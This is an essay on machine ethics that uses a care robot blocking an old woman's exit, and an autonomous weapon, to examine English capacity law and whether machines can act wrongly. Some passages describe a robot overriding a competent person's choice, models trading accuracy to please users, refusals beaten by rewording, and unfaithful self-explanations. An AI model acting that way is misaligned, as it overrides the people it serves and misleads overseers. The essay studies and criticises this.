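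A care robot should not block an adult from leaving solely for her own safety if she has capacity and knows the risk. Blocking her may be justified if it protects someone else from serious harm, or if she asked the robot to do it and hasn't since told it to stop. If she lacks capacity for this decision, blocking her can be permissible when the harm is serious and reasonably likely, nothing milder would work, and the robot moves out of her way as soon as the danger has passed. Even then, a carer should find out why she wants to leave.

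Holding her adds pain, fear and a risk of injury. A grip that would not harm a younger person might break an old woman's wrist, and she may struggle because a machine has seized her. Only a grave and immediate danger, such as the lorry, could justify holding her, and only for seconds.

### Autonomy now or autonomy later

The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper would agree that an informed choice should have great weight. Their ethical framework for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a home robot for frail older people, puts autonomy (running one's own life) ahead of safety and social contact. They argue that an old person is no less an adult than a middle-aged one. A forgetful man of forty who walks badly after an accident still has the right to make his own mistakes, and so does a woman of eighty with stiff legs and a poor memory.

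Their framework is for people who have capacity, so it doesn't settle what to do about severe dementia. For everyone else, it means that a sensor can alert the householder instead of a call centre when she has missed her tablets, and that she can decide for herself whether a fall is an emergency.

To test the framework, Draper and others ran 21 focus groups with 123 people in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Jenkins and Draper report that some participants were aged 62 to 95, some were professional carers, and others cared for a relative or friend without pay. All the groups discussed the same four scenarios. The researchers recruited largely from the project's existing panels, so the study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each opinion is.

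In the scenario, Louis also uses the robot to play online poker, and his relatives want to reprogram it to stop him. The professional carers usually thought the gambling was up to him as long as he had mental capacity, and some suspected that the relatives were protecting their inheritance. Some of the older participants were more sympathetic to the family. One said the children would have to "pick up the pieces", and another pointed out that Louis might lose his house.

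Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers' interests matter too, and that an older person's fairly trivial interest, such as gambling for fun, should give way to a carer's interest in not inheriting debts. In England children don't inherit their parents' debts, but they may well have to take in a father who has gambled away his home. Jenkins and Draper also argue that it can be right to limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. This argument has some appeal in Marie's case. If she hardly moves, her ulcers may not heal and she may end up unable to go anywhere, so a robot that nags her now could leave her freer later.

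I doubt that this argument can justify much more than nagging.

This argument treats autonomy as something to maximise over a lifetime, but for Sorell and Draper autonomy includes the right to decide how to trade this year against the next. A woman of 88 may sensibly prefer one winter of going out to three winters indoors. The argument would also permit a robot to lock away a forty-year-old's cigarettes. It may even count against the robot blocking the door, because people who stop walking lose strength and balance, and a woman who stays in all winter may be more likely to fall in the spring.

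The daughter's interests don't justify blocking the door either. If her mother breaks a hip, the daughter may spend months looking after her, which gives her good reason to complain, bargain or refuse. A Dutch professional carer in the focus groups took a similar view of Louis's case, saying that his relatives can't force him but may tell him they can no longer take care of him.

### Deprivation of liberty in English law

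The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, is close to Sorell and Draper's view where a person has capacity. Carers must presume that an adult has capacity, and must not conclude that she lacks it just because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a woman who can't manage her investments may still be able to decide to go for a walk.

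If she lacks capacity, carers must act in her best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would do. They may restrain her only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to how likely and serious the harm is. Parliament wrote these rules for human carers, who can have reasonable beliefs. For a robot to block the door lawfully, a person presumably must have formed the required beliefs about this particular woman, and a threshold that the manufacturer set for all its customers would probably not be enough.

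More severe restrictions can amount to a deprivation of liberty. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights then requires a legal procedure and gives the person the right to challenge the detention in court. Hospitals and care homes use an administrative process called the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. If the person is in her own home, a court decides, usually the Court of Protection.

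In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of three disabled people who lacked capacity to decide where to live. Under the majority's "acid test", such a person was deprived of liberty if she was "under continuous supervision and control" and not free to leave. It made no difference whether she was content, the place was homely or her carers meant well. A woman without capacity would have met both conditions if a robot watched her all day and would never let her out alone, even if she never tried to leave.

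Seven justices of the Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* on 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Courts must now look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how carers apply them. They may also consider the purpose of the restrictions, how normal the setting is, and how closely it resembles a prison cell. A person who lacks capacity can give what the court calls valid consent if she has a basic understanding of how she lives and shows that she accepts it. On this approach, the justices thought two of the three people in *Cheshire West* had not been deprived of their liberty, and they reserved their opinion on the third.

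Parts of the judgment would help someone defending the robot. The UK Supreme Court's example of a fairly limited restriction is locking a care home's doors to stop people who can't look after themselves from wandering into the street. It adds that someone living in her own home, as she wishes, would be deprived of her liberty only by more severe restrictions, such as a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion.

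Her objection, however, would count heavily towards finding that she is deprived of her liberty. Courts will usually reach that conclusion if the circumstances suggest detention and a person without capacity shows that she doesn't accept them (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, 2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists attempts to leave among the signs of objection.

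Judges have since given objections great weight. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026), on the website Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, describes an October hearing about BW, a young autistic woman who has her own flat and holds the key. She may go out with staff, or alone under an agreement about where she can go. The council argued that this was a long way from a prison cell. But BW was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed, and Judge Hilder called her situation the "very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards. In another case that month, a person's objections to a curfew were "compelling" evidence, according to *P's objections to early evening curfew are "compelling" evidence* (2026), on the same website.

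Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Lady Hale had wanted a broad definition because such vulnerable people need a regular independent check on their care. In 2026 the justices replied that other rights protect them, and that people in care already have external reviews and audits. That reply is less convincing for a woman whose daughter bought a robot online, because a professional might never visit her. The court did acknowledge that carers can misuse electronic monitoring and physical restraint even in a person's own home, in a passage quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*.

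A robot could also make consent harder to recognise. A woman who has learned that the robot never moves away from the door may stop going there, and its records would then contain no objections. The court said that mere acquiescence may not be enough for consent, and that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. The Department tells practitioners to ask how they know what the person understands and wants, which is a better question than whether she complies.

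A restriction may be wrong even if a court finds that it isn't a deprivation of liberty. The finding means only that the safeguards of Article 5 don't apply. Carers must still act in the person's best interests and look for something less restrictive.

### The blocked door with capacity

In the original case the woman understands the risk, has weighed it and tells the robot to move. Blocking her is impermissible, and the Mental Capacity Act gives nobody the power to do it for her own good. A higher predicted risk would justify a clearer warning, but she would still be free to ignore it. Her daughter can't consent on her behalf. If she agreed to the blocking when the robot arrived, she withdrew her agreement by telling it to move.

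The answer could change if she endangered other people, for instance by leaving a pan of oil on a lit stove in a block of flats. The robot might then stand in her way long enough to tell her about the pan, though turning off the gas would be better. The courts also deal with restrictions that protect others, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty and public protection post-AGNI* (2026) discusses one such case, about a man known as ZZ.

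Her consent can also change as one machine passes it to another. Suppose she tells a bedside robot that it may help her avoid falls, thinking of reminders to put on her slippers. It sends "consents to fall prevention" to the robot in the hall, which sends "restrict exit" to an electronic lock. Each message looks like a reasonable reading of the one before, but she never agreed to a locked door. Human carers also misreport things at handovers, though a nurse who sees her pulling at the handle can ask what she wants. The machines should pass on exactly which action she agreed to and for how long. If she refuses any one machine, her earlier consent should be cancelled for all of them.

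### The blocked door without capacity

Now suppose she has advanced dementia. On a winter night, in her nightdress, she wants to cross a main road to fetch her children from a school that closed decades ago. She can't weigh the danger of the traffic because she doesn't believe it is there. The robot may block the door for a few minutes while it calls a carer, provided someone responsible for her care has already judged that she can't make this decision and that milder steps won't work. In law this would probably be restraint rather than a deprivation of liberty. The draft Northern Irish code attached to the judgment treats a short reaction to an immediate event as restraint, although the court said the draft needs revision.

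Her wish to go out still matters. She may be restless or lonely, and a carer could walk round the block with her. If the robot instead blocks her every evening for months while she keeps trying to leave, a court could well find that she is deprived of her liberty, even in her own flat. If a public body arranges her care or knows about the robot, that body should then seek the court's authorisation or end the restriction.

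### The blocked door when capacity fluctuates

Many people with dementia are clear at some times and confused at others. Suppose the woman is usually clear in the morning and confused by evening. A rule against going out after five would suit most evenings but wrong her on those when she was clear. Under the Act, she needs to be able to make the decision when it has to be made, and she need only retain the relevant information for a short time. If she only wants to post a letter, and is confused now but will probably be clear tomorrow, her carers should wait and ask her then.

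The robot could ask where she is going and whether she knows about the ice. A sensible answer is a good reason to let her pass. If she seems badly confused, it could delay her briefly while it connects her to someone who knows her, since a few minutes' delay would harm her much less than being hit by a car. That reasoning wouldn't justify keeping her in all night because nobody answered the phone. If she seems content with the arrangement on some days and objects on others, the Department advises care providers to refer the case to the local authority or the Court of Protection.

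One morning, when she is thinking clearly, she might tell the robot, "Don't let me out at night, whatever I say." Her instruction deserves respect, because she knows what her evenings are like and is trying to protect herself. But she can cancel it on any evening when she is thinking clearly, and under the draft Northern Irish code a person with capacity can't consent in advance to being deprived of liberty after losing capacity. The instruction is good evidence of what she wants, but someone still has to find out whether she is thinking clearly that evening.

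## Can the machine itself act wrongly?

The people in the city had a right not to be killed, and the woman had a right to leave her flat. But a landslide can kill people without violating their rights, so the weapon and the robot may not have violated any rights either. Most writers on the subject think that no existing machine can act wrongly. They disagree about what a machine would need to be capable of it, and a few think that some machines could act wrongly without having minds.

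### Four capacities

Semler argues that a being needs two capacities to be a deontic moral agent, meaning one whose actions can be wrong. It must be able to act intentionally, so that its behaviour comes from its beliefs, desires and intentions, and it must have moral concepts. Unlike a ceiling fan, a lion acts intentionally when it brings down a gazelle, but it has no concept of wrongness. Semler thinks it would be unfair to hold a creature to standards it lacks the concepts to understand.

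Responsible moral agents, who can also deserve blame, need two further capacities. They must respond to moral reasons, which means noticing what matters morally in a situation, treating it as a reason and being able to change course because of it. They must also have moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is wrong and how moral reasons bear on each other.

Lennie, the farmhand in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, has only the first two. He has an unspecified cognitive impairment, and he kills several animals and finally a woman without meaning to. He knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler thinks Lennie did act wrongly, though he isn't responsible for it. Children old enough to have moral concepts belong in the same group. Psychopaths may belong there too, if they know which acts are wrong but don't see this as a reason to avoid them. Semler leaves that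 open because few available studies include clinical psychopaths and the findings often conflict.

In a harder case, Huckleberry Finn protects Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to the right moral reasons without knowing it. Semler agrees but denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't understand why he is right. Many readers would give Huck at least as much credit as a boy who had merely learned the correct rule, so the demand for understanding may be too strict.

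Semler argues that Lennie and the children belong to a separate class of beings, who can do wrong without being responsible. One objection is that they are simply responsible to a low degree. Semler replies that, unlike responsibility, being open to moral judgment doesn't come in degrees. An act can be partly right, but it makes no sense to say that somebody is partly the sort of being whose acts can be right or wrong. Children acquire moral concepts gradually, however, and Semler admits that the boundary is vague. The opposite objection is that these beings aren't moral agents at all. Semler answers it with the example of Suzie's punch, which people call wrong even when there is nobody to teach.

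On Semler's account, moral agency does not require consciousness. A being that worked exactly as a human adult does, but had no experiences, would still be a moral agent, so a machine could be one in principle. Semler nevertheless concludes that existing AI systems are neither kind of agent, because they have no mental states and don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. If that is right, the weapon lacks even the lion's kind of agency. Its software labelled houses as military, but it had no belief about who lived in them and no intention to kill anyone. The care robot had only an estimate of the risk of a fall and a rule for what to do when it was high. Neither machine acted in Semler's sense, so neither acted wrongly.

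### How does a machine's victim suffer a wrong?

That verdict makes it hard to explain how the victims are wronged. The philosopher Linda Eggert points out that, on the usual theory, violating someone's right means breaching a duty to that person. A machine that can't recognise anybody's rights has no duties to breach. So if a weapon kills a child, and no human has breached a duty either, nobody seems to have violated the child's right to life. Eggert calls the problem "Agency Without Duties", because the machine selects whom to harm but has none of the duties that constrain a person making such choices.

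When a machine causes harm, a designer or operator has often breached a duty, and then it is clear who did wrong. Eggert considers three possible views of harms that can't be traced to any human breach.

One answer is that the victim had bad luck, like a swimmer attacked by a shark. If the wind sets a trolley rolling and it kills a pedestrian, nobody has wronged her, but a reckless driver who ran her over would have. A death under a self-driving car seems to fit neither case. Eggert objects that the bad-luck view understates the victim's right, since people whose rights are violated usually have a claim to compensation. But governments also compensate people injured by vaccines, without supposing that anyone wronged them. A better objection is that nobody sends a shark, whereas somebody released the weapon that burned the houses in the city, and a company wrote the rule about doors that left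 the woman stuck in her hall.

Judith Thomson thought that something could violate a person's rights without acting. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagines a man falling from a cliff who will crush the person below. Thomson thinks that person may kill him, because he is about to violate their right not to be killed. By the same reasoning, the weapon could have violated the rights of everyone in the city. Jeff McMahan replied that neither a falling boulder nor a charging tiger can violate a right, since neither can be subject to a moral constraint. Eggert suggests that saying the weapon can violate rights but the boulder cannot would probably require a new kind of agent, one that can breach duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them. It is hard to see how such an agent could have duties.

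Designers could also build machines that act *as if* they had duties. Eggert calls this the moral room, after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The person in the moral room looks up answers to moral problems. Eggert finds this approach unsatisfying because it leaves out what she calls moral receptiveness, which includes perceiving the moral features of a situation, reasoning about new ones, and caring whether one gets them right.

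A simpler difficulty is that the moral room may prevent some wrongs but can't explain the ones that happen. If the care robot's rulebook contains the right answer, the robot lets the woman pass and no wrong occurs. But when the rulebook is wrong, the robot doesn't breach a duty, because it only acts as if it had duties.

The city and door cases have a simpler explanation. The artillery crew with the faulty map would have violated the residents' rights, and nobody thinks the shells would have needed duties for that to be true. The commander who released the weapon seems to be in much the same position as the crew. The manufacturer is in a worse position, because the robot followed its rule. Eggert's puzzle remains for machines whose behaviour is so remote from any human decision that it no longer counts as something people did with them.

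### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders deny that a moral agent needs mental states. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they imagine an observer who watches two agents, H and W, dealing with a hospital patient. Both take in information about the patient, change their behaviour without outside direction, and learn from experience. H kills the patient and W cures her. One agent is human and the other artificial. Floridi and Sanders think the observer can call both moral agents without knowing which is which.

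They define an agent as anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features the observer considers. A moral agent is one whose actions can cause moral good or evil.

An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to look inside a mind, which is hard enough with humans. It also lets people identify the source of an evil that no individual intended, and then modify, disconnect or delete the program. Floridi and Sanders accept that a program is not responsible for what it does. People praise rescue dogs for saving lives, although the dogs may think they are playing a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so he was the source of an evil for which he was not responsible.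 Semler welcomes the separation of agency from responsibility but thinks Oedipus is a poor example, because Oedipus plausibly had the capacity to be responsible.

If the weapon's software learned as it flew, Floridi and Sanders would probably say that the weapon did evil. On their account, a robot with one fixed rule about falls might not be an agent, but it could become one if it adjusted its threshold by watching the woman walk. Learning seems the wrong test, because she has the same complaint against both robots.

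Kenneth Einar Himma takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), arguing that moral agents must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what they ought to do and apply moral rules, and that these abilities presuppose consciousness. Part of the argument is that moral agents are accountable, and it makes little sense to punish something that can't feel anything. This is a better argument that unconscious machines can't be responsible agents than that they can't be deontic agents, since people can judge Lennie's act wrong without wanting to punish him. If Himma is right, no test of the weapon's behaviour could settle whether it did wrong, because an unconscious machine might pass every test.

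Deborah Johnson objects that a device alone is not an agent. Amanda Sharkey (2020), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, reports Johnson's example of a landmine, which may be a long way from the people who designed and laid it but is in the ground only because of them. If engineers replaced it with a mine that assessed the situation before exploding, people would still have had a hand in the rules for that assessment. Johnson therefore treats the device, its designer and its user as a single moral entity that people can evaluate together.

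This fits the blocked door almost perfectly, since someone at the manufacturer wrote the rule. It fits the city less well if the targeting software learned from examples, because then no programmer wrote a rule classifying houses as military targets. Patrick Hew answers that humans also supplied the method by which the machine learned its rules. But children don't choose how they learn either, and they grow up to be moral agents. Nobody disputes that humans are involved when a machine's rules originate with them, but that doesn't show that the machine can't be an agent as well.

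Johnson and Keith Miller later argued that there is no truth to discover about whether computers are moral agents. They said that one group of researchers favours the idea because it supports computer modelling, while another resists it because it distances people from responsibility for what they build. Sharkey finds their argument convincing. The risk of distancing people from responsibility is a good reason to be careful about telling a manufacturer that its weapon is a moral agent, but it isn't evidence that the description is false.

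### Machines that could not do wrong

John Hooker argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a truly autonomous machine would never act wrongly, because strictly speaking nobody does.

Hooker defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito bite and a hiccup have only physical explanations, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both kinds. A machine is an agent if people can reasonably explain its behaviour by its reasons, even if they could also predict everything it does from its program. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes dirty. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are getting rusty and its mechanic has advised it to stay away from water. If the owner can routinely deal with the robot in this way, it is rational to regard it as an agent.

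The next step, which comes from Kant, is that reasons that justify an act for me must justify it for everyone who has them. Someone who lies for convenience is therefore choosing a policy of lying for everyone who finds it convenient. But if all those people lied, nobody would believe them, and lying would no longer be useful. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasoning contradicts itself. On this view, incoherent reasons can't explain behaviour, so the lie is mere behaviour, like the hiccup, and not an action. The same is true of everything else unethical.

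By this standard, the weapon's behaviour in the city was not an action, whatever was going on in its software. Hooker applies a more specific principle to cases like the door, which forbids agents to choose a plan that they should expect to conflict with another agent's ethical plan. A passer-by may drag a pedestrian out of the path of an unseen car, as in Mill's case of the collapsing bridge, because the pedestrian planned to cross only if the road was clear. The woman's plan, by contrast, already allowed for the chance of a fall, so a robot that was autonomous in Hooker's sense would let her go.

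The argument is weakest in its step about explanation. "He lied because it was convenient" explains a lie without justifying it. A general who bombs a city to terrify the survivors has a reason that anyone can follow. If the bombing isn't an action, no one has ever done wrong on purpose. Hooker accepts part of this consequence and suggests that ethical theory would do better without the notion of responsibility. The argument should give designers little reassurance, because a machine that can give reasons for what it does may still have bad ones.

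### Robots as members of the moral community

Gogoshin (2021) argues in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that some robots could be responsible for what they do. The argument starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that responsible agents are the proper targets of practices such as blame, resentment and praise. Gogoshin concludes that these practices respond mostly to behaviour.

Gogoshin argues that people program one another to follow moral rules through reactions such as resentment. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, and next time he may keep his promise only to avoid that feeling. Nobody will hold this against him, since motives are hard to see and few people ask why someone did the right thing. If following the rules reliably is enough to make a person responsible, it should be enough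 for a robot, provided that engineers can build one that does so. A stricter standard might exclude many people who behave well mainly because they fear embarrassment.

Gogoshin admits that if a robot caused a mass killing, people might see no purpose in blaming it and would pursue the humans behind it. The robot couldn't feel guilty, and nobody could forgive it. But Gogoshin thinks a robot could be responsible without ever being an appropriate target of active blame.

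Oddly, this implies that a machine could fail to be responsible for its wrongs because it commits them consistently. A weapon that had carried out a thousand lawful strikes before it destroyed the city might well count as responsible for destroying it. The care robot probably would not count as responsible for blocking the door, because it does so whenever the predicted risk is high, and Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that responsibility requires.

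Gogoshin may also underestimate how much people care about motives. Someone who learns that a friend visited her in hospital to win a bet stops being grateful, although the discovery doesn't change how the friend behaved. She had been grateful for the friend's motive, even though she had to guess at it at first.

Amanda Sharkey doubts that anything without a living body will develop a sense of morality. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces human morality to the brain chemistry of attachment in mammals. Mammals look after themselves, and evolution extended that care to their young and other close kin, so they feel awful when their offspring are in danger. Approval, shame and social rules grew out of these feelings. A robot can't feel pain or care about itself, so it has no concern to extend to others.

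That may explain why an apology from the robot would sound hollow. But it is an account of how morality developed in one group of animals, and morality could develop in other ways. Sharkey offers the account as a reason to be sceptical about future machines, and it can't support much more than that.

### Can an optimising system respond to a norm?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) claims to prove that today's language models can't respond to norms, because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

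Sarma argues that a norm-responsive system must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable. A system that maximizes a single score can't do this, because a large enough gain in one value outweighs any loss in another. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user normally adds 10, the system will still give up accuracy as soon as doing so yields 101 points of satisfaction. A norm-responsive system must also be able to stop. In Sarma's example, an aircraft's instruments contradict each other in a storm. An autopilot goes on calculating from the meaningless readings, while a human pilot is alarmed and stops. On this view, a trained refusal is just another high-scoring answer, and a safety filter is an external control, not a boundary the system itself maintains.

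The comparison with the pilot fits the case of the city, because an officer who saw most of a city marked as military would suspect the software and stop, and the weapon had no comparable check. Sarma's point about trading fits less well. The weapon had classified the civilians' homes as military, so it never traded civilian lives for military advantage. The rule of proportionality also requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so a machine that rejected all such trades couldn't apply the law.

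The robot at the door has a fixed rule about falls and may not be optimising anything. Sarma distinguishes rules from norms, which also cover situations that nobody listed in advance. A nurse who accepts the norm of respecting an adult's choices can apply it to a walk, a glass of sherry or a choice of partner. The robot has no way to detect when its rule doesn't apply.

The argument falls short of a proof, however. The score shapes the model during training, but the finished model doesn't normally use the score when it answers. Natural selection also favours whatever reproduces best, and it has produced people who would die rather than betray a friend. So an optimising process can create something that doesn't treat everything as tradeable. The training method alone therefore doesn't establish Sarma's claim that optimisation fully determines every step a language model takes. Sarma also concedes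 that no outside observation could conclusively show that a system has the required alarm, even in a biological case, so the test is hard to apply. The argument does give a good reason to distrust any refusal that a user can overcome by rewording the request.

### How a robot ought to be

One can criticise a machine without settling whether it is an agent. *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* (Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen, 2019) distinguishes duties, which only moral agents have, from norms about how things ought to be. A clock ought to show the right time, and a chair ought not to collapse under a person's weight. Neither has duties, but clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, and a shop that sells unreliable ones ought to warn customers.

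They derive similar norms for care robots from human dignity. A robot ought to be such that it doesn't harm people or block their autonomous agency or thinking, and it ought to support them in all three respects. A robot that isn't a moral agent doesn't literally breach a duty, any more than a falling tree does. But it can do severe harm that would breach a duty if a moral agent did it, and they argue that in this sense it can violate the claims of human dignity.

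The norm against blocking people's agency fits the case of the woman in her coat. Her robot works exactly as its manufacturer specified, but it is still not as a care robot ought to be. This explains how something can be wrong with a machine that hasn't malfunctioned. The norm that robots should protect vulnerable people conflicts with this one, but Laitinen and colleagues say that carers can err through too much safety as well as too much risk. Similarly, a weapon ought not to be one that misidentifies a city as a military target, whatever its commander had reason to believe.

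Their account doesn't fully solve Eggert's puzzle. If a carpenter takes every reasonable care and the chair collapses anyway, the chair was not as it ought to be, but it is doubtful that anyone has wronged the person who was sitting in it. The norm sets a standard that people have duties to meet, and Laitinen and colleagues list engineers, sellers, users, maintenance staff and legislators among those people. The woman can say that no robot should be like this one, and take her complaint to those who could have made it different. That covers most of what people want to say about both machines without requiring either to have a mind.

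### The AI agents of 2026

Semler's conclusion that existing AI systems are not moral agents is based on models from 2023 and 2024, up to OpenAI's o1. Semler argues that they have no mental states, relying partly on an idea of Daniel Dennett's. In the version Semler finds most plausible, a system has beliefs and desires if they are a useful way to explain its behaviour. Semler thought it more useful to remember that the chatbots of the time were predicting the next word. A person playing twenty questions chooses an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may name a different object if the user asks it to regenerate the last reply, because every object that fits its answers so far is still possible.

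Semler's other example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. If the rules of chess changed, it would keep making moves that were now illegal, however many games it lost, because its training was over. Semler also cites studies in which language models failed at long multiplication, complicated plans and tool use.

Those failures are no longer typical of the best systems. The AI agents of late 2026 plan and complete long pieces of work, routinely use tools, and prove new theorems. When such an agent finds one approach blocked and tries another, the easiest way to predict its next step is often to ask what it is trying to achieve. It can follow a new chess rule in the next game after being told about it. It may keep notes between sessions, but its underlying network usually stays fixed, whereas Semler expects a genuine agent to keep learning after its release.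 By Semler's own test of usefulness, the case against mental states is weaker than it was, but it still has some force. Semler also doubts that a system trained mainly on text represents the world and not only words, and better performance doesn't settle that.

Semler's argument about morality depends less on how capable the machine is. A man may keep a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. Semler thinks chatbots are always like this man. They avoid racist answers because human raters marked those answers down, and would give them if the raters had liked them.

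But something similar is true of children. A boy whose parents rewarded cruelty might well have grown up cruel. Semler replies that children later learn to reflect on the principles they grew up with, and doubts that training of this kind can give a machine that ability. It therefore matters whether an AI agent still acts on a moral consideration in a situation unlike its training, when going against it would win approval. The agent's own account of its reasons would not be enough to show this, because studies Semler cites found that models' explanations can leave out what influenced their answers.

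Even a poor result would be evidence mainly against responsible agency, because a deontic agent needs only to act intentionally and have moral concepts. A system that can apply "cruel" and "unfair" sensibly to unfamiliar cases may already have the concepts, and whether it acts intentionally is much less clear than it was in 2024. Some of today's AI agents might therefore be able to do wrong in the way Lennie can. Semler's evidence no longer rules this out, but there isn't yet enough evidence to establish it.

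The weapon and the care robot are much simpler than that. The weapon matches objects to categories and attacks them, and the robot compares an estimate with a threshold. But suppose the manufacturer replaces the threshold with one of the new AI agents. The woman says she knows about the ice but wants to go out anyway. The robot answers that it would be wrong to keep her in against her will, but does not move. It would be much harder to say that this robot had only malfunctioned, though the manufacturer would be just as responsible.

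## Do weapons, care robots and people answer to the same principles?

Even if today's machines can't act wrongly, the people who build and use them need principles for deciding what the machines will do. The simplest view is that one morality covers every context. On this view, a woman is bound by the same principles when she drives to work, trains with the army reserve and looks after her father. McMahan's account of killing in war fits this view, but Walzer's doesn't, because it gives soldiers on both sides an equal right to kill each other, and nobody would give a mugger and his victim that right.

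If McMahan is right, we would expect the woman's principles to stay the same when she builds a machine for each of her three jobs.

### Eggert's double divergence

Eggert, who raised the puzzle about agency without duties, doubts that weapons, care robots and people would all answer to the same principles. Eggert thinks the principles may differ between kinds of machine, and between a machine and a person in the same situation, and calls this "double divergence".

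In Eggert's view, a driverless car should minimise the harm to everybody when a crash is unavoidable, while an autonomous weapon should find and attack only people who are liable to be harmed. Eggert thinks these aims are too different to come from one set of principles. The car's principles also differ from a human driver's, and the weapon's from a soldier's. So an army reservist would follow one set of principles for both driving and fighting, but her car and her weapon would each follow a different set.

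Eggert doesn't discuss care robots, and might not accept extending the idea to them. But if different machines do fall under different principles, those for weapons and care robots should differ at least as much as those for weapons and cars, because cars and weapons mostly harm strangers, while a care robot lives with the person it is most likely to harm.

| | Autonomous weapon | Care robot |
|---|---|---|
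| What could justify the harm | The person is liable to be harmed, or the harm is a proportionate side effect of a legitimate attack | The person agrees, or lacks capacity and would otherwise come to serious harm |
| Relation to the person harmed | An enemy or a bystander | The person it is there to help |
| Reversibility | Death is permanent, and so are many injuries | She can usually go out tomorrow instead, but not to a funeral she has missed |
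| Time to consult a person | Seconds for an incoming missile, days for a radar station | Seconds at a kerb, otherwise usually minutes or hours |
| Who may authorise the act | A commander, within the law of war | The person herself or, if she lacks capacity, her carers or a court |

It isn't obvious from this which machine needs the stricter rules. A weapon does far worse damage, but the woman let the care robot into her home and relies on it, so when it acts against her it also breaches her trust. She would feel quite differently about a nurse standing in her way than about a stranger, who would only be a nuisance.

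The largest difference is in who may authorise the act. In care, the person who would be harmed can usually veto it. An enemy soldier's permission isn't needed, but surrender comes close to a veto. A soldier who raises his hands makes it impermissible to shoot him, much as the woman makes it impermissible to block her when she tells the robot to move. A weapon that can't detect raised hands therefore has much the same defect as a robot that can't recognise the word "move".

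### One set of principles, different facts

That similarity suggests a reply to Eggert, which is that different rules can follow from the same moral principle. Drivers must keep to 30 km/h outside some schools and may do 110 on a motorway, but both limits apply the principle that drivers shouldn't endanger people unreasonably. The reasonable speed depends on who might run into the road.

A single principle for both machines might forbid them to kill, injure or confine anyone unless the person is liable to it, has agreed to it, or needs it and can't decide for herself, or unless it can't be avoided in preventing something much worse. The exceptions that apply in war are nearly always liability and unavoidable harm, while those that apply in a home are usually agreement or incapacity.

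We can test whether the same principles apply by swapping the machines and keeping the other facts the same. If a burglar attacks the old woman, the care robot may pin him against the wall because he is liable to be harmed, even though people mostly discuss liability in connection with war. If an armed ground robot detects a confused old man wandering towards a minefield, it may block his path for the same reason that a care robot may stop someone from walking in front of an unseen lorry. In both cases, what the machine may do depends on the people involved and not on the kind of machine.

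Liability matters for cars too. If a car's brakes fail and it must hit either a gunman firing into a crowd or a bystander, it should surely hit the gunman. But a car hardly ever has any information about who is liable. A weapon has to keep harm to civilians as low as it can.

Treating people and machines differently here also seems odd. Eggert assumes that a person's principles are the same on the road and on the battlefield, although the facts differ enormously. If those differences don't require separate principles for the driver and the soldier, it is hard to see why they should for the car and the weapon. Eggert could answer that the argument concerns narrow AI, software built for a single task. A person on the battlefield can still draw on all of morality, but a car's software contains nothing about who is liable. That is a good reason for engineers to write different rules for the two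 machines, but it doesn't show that they need different principles for deciding which rules to write.

So different kinds of machine probably need different rules under the same principles. This matters in practice because a good rule for one machine can be bad for another. "When in doubt, do nothing" is a sensible default for a weapon, since doing nothing means holding fire. It is also sensible for a care robot at the door, but it is terrible when the woman may have collapsed on the bathroom floor, because doing nothing means leaving her there.

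### Which machine would people ban?

The public has sometimes objected more to care robots than to military ones. Prescott (2013), in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, reports a 2012 Eurobarometer poll for the European Commission in which 60% of people wanted to ban robots from the care of children, elderly and disabled people, while 7% wanted to ban them from military use. The British figures were similar, according to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?*. There, 61% wanted a ban in care, and 64% named the military and security as a priority for robotics.

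The poll covered broad areas of use, and military robots include machines that defuse bombs. The question about care grouped old people with small children. The results therefore don't show that Europeans preferred killer robots to robots that help old people.

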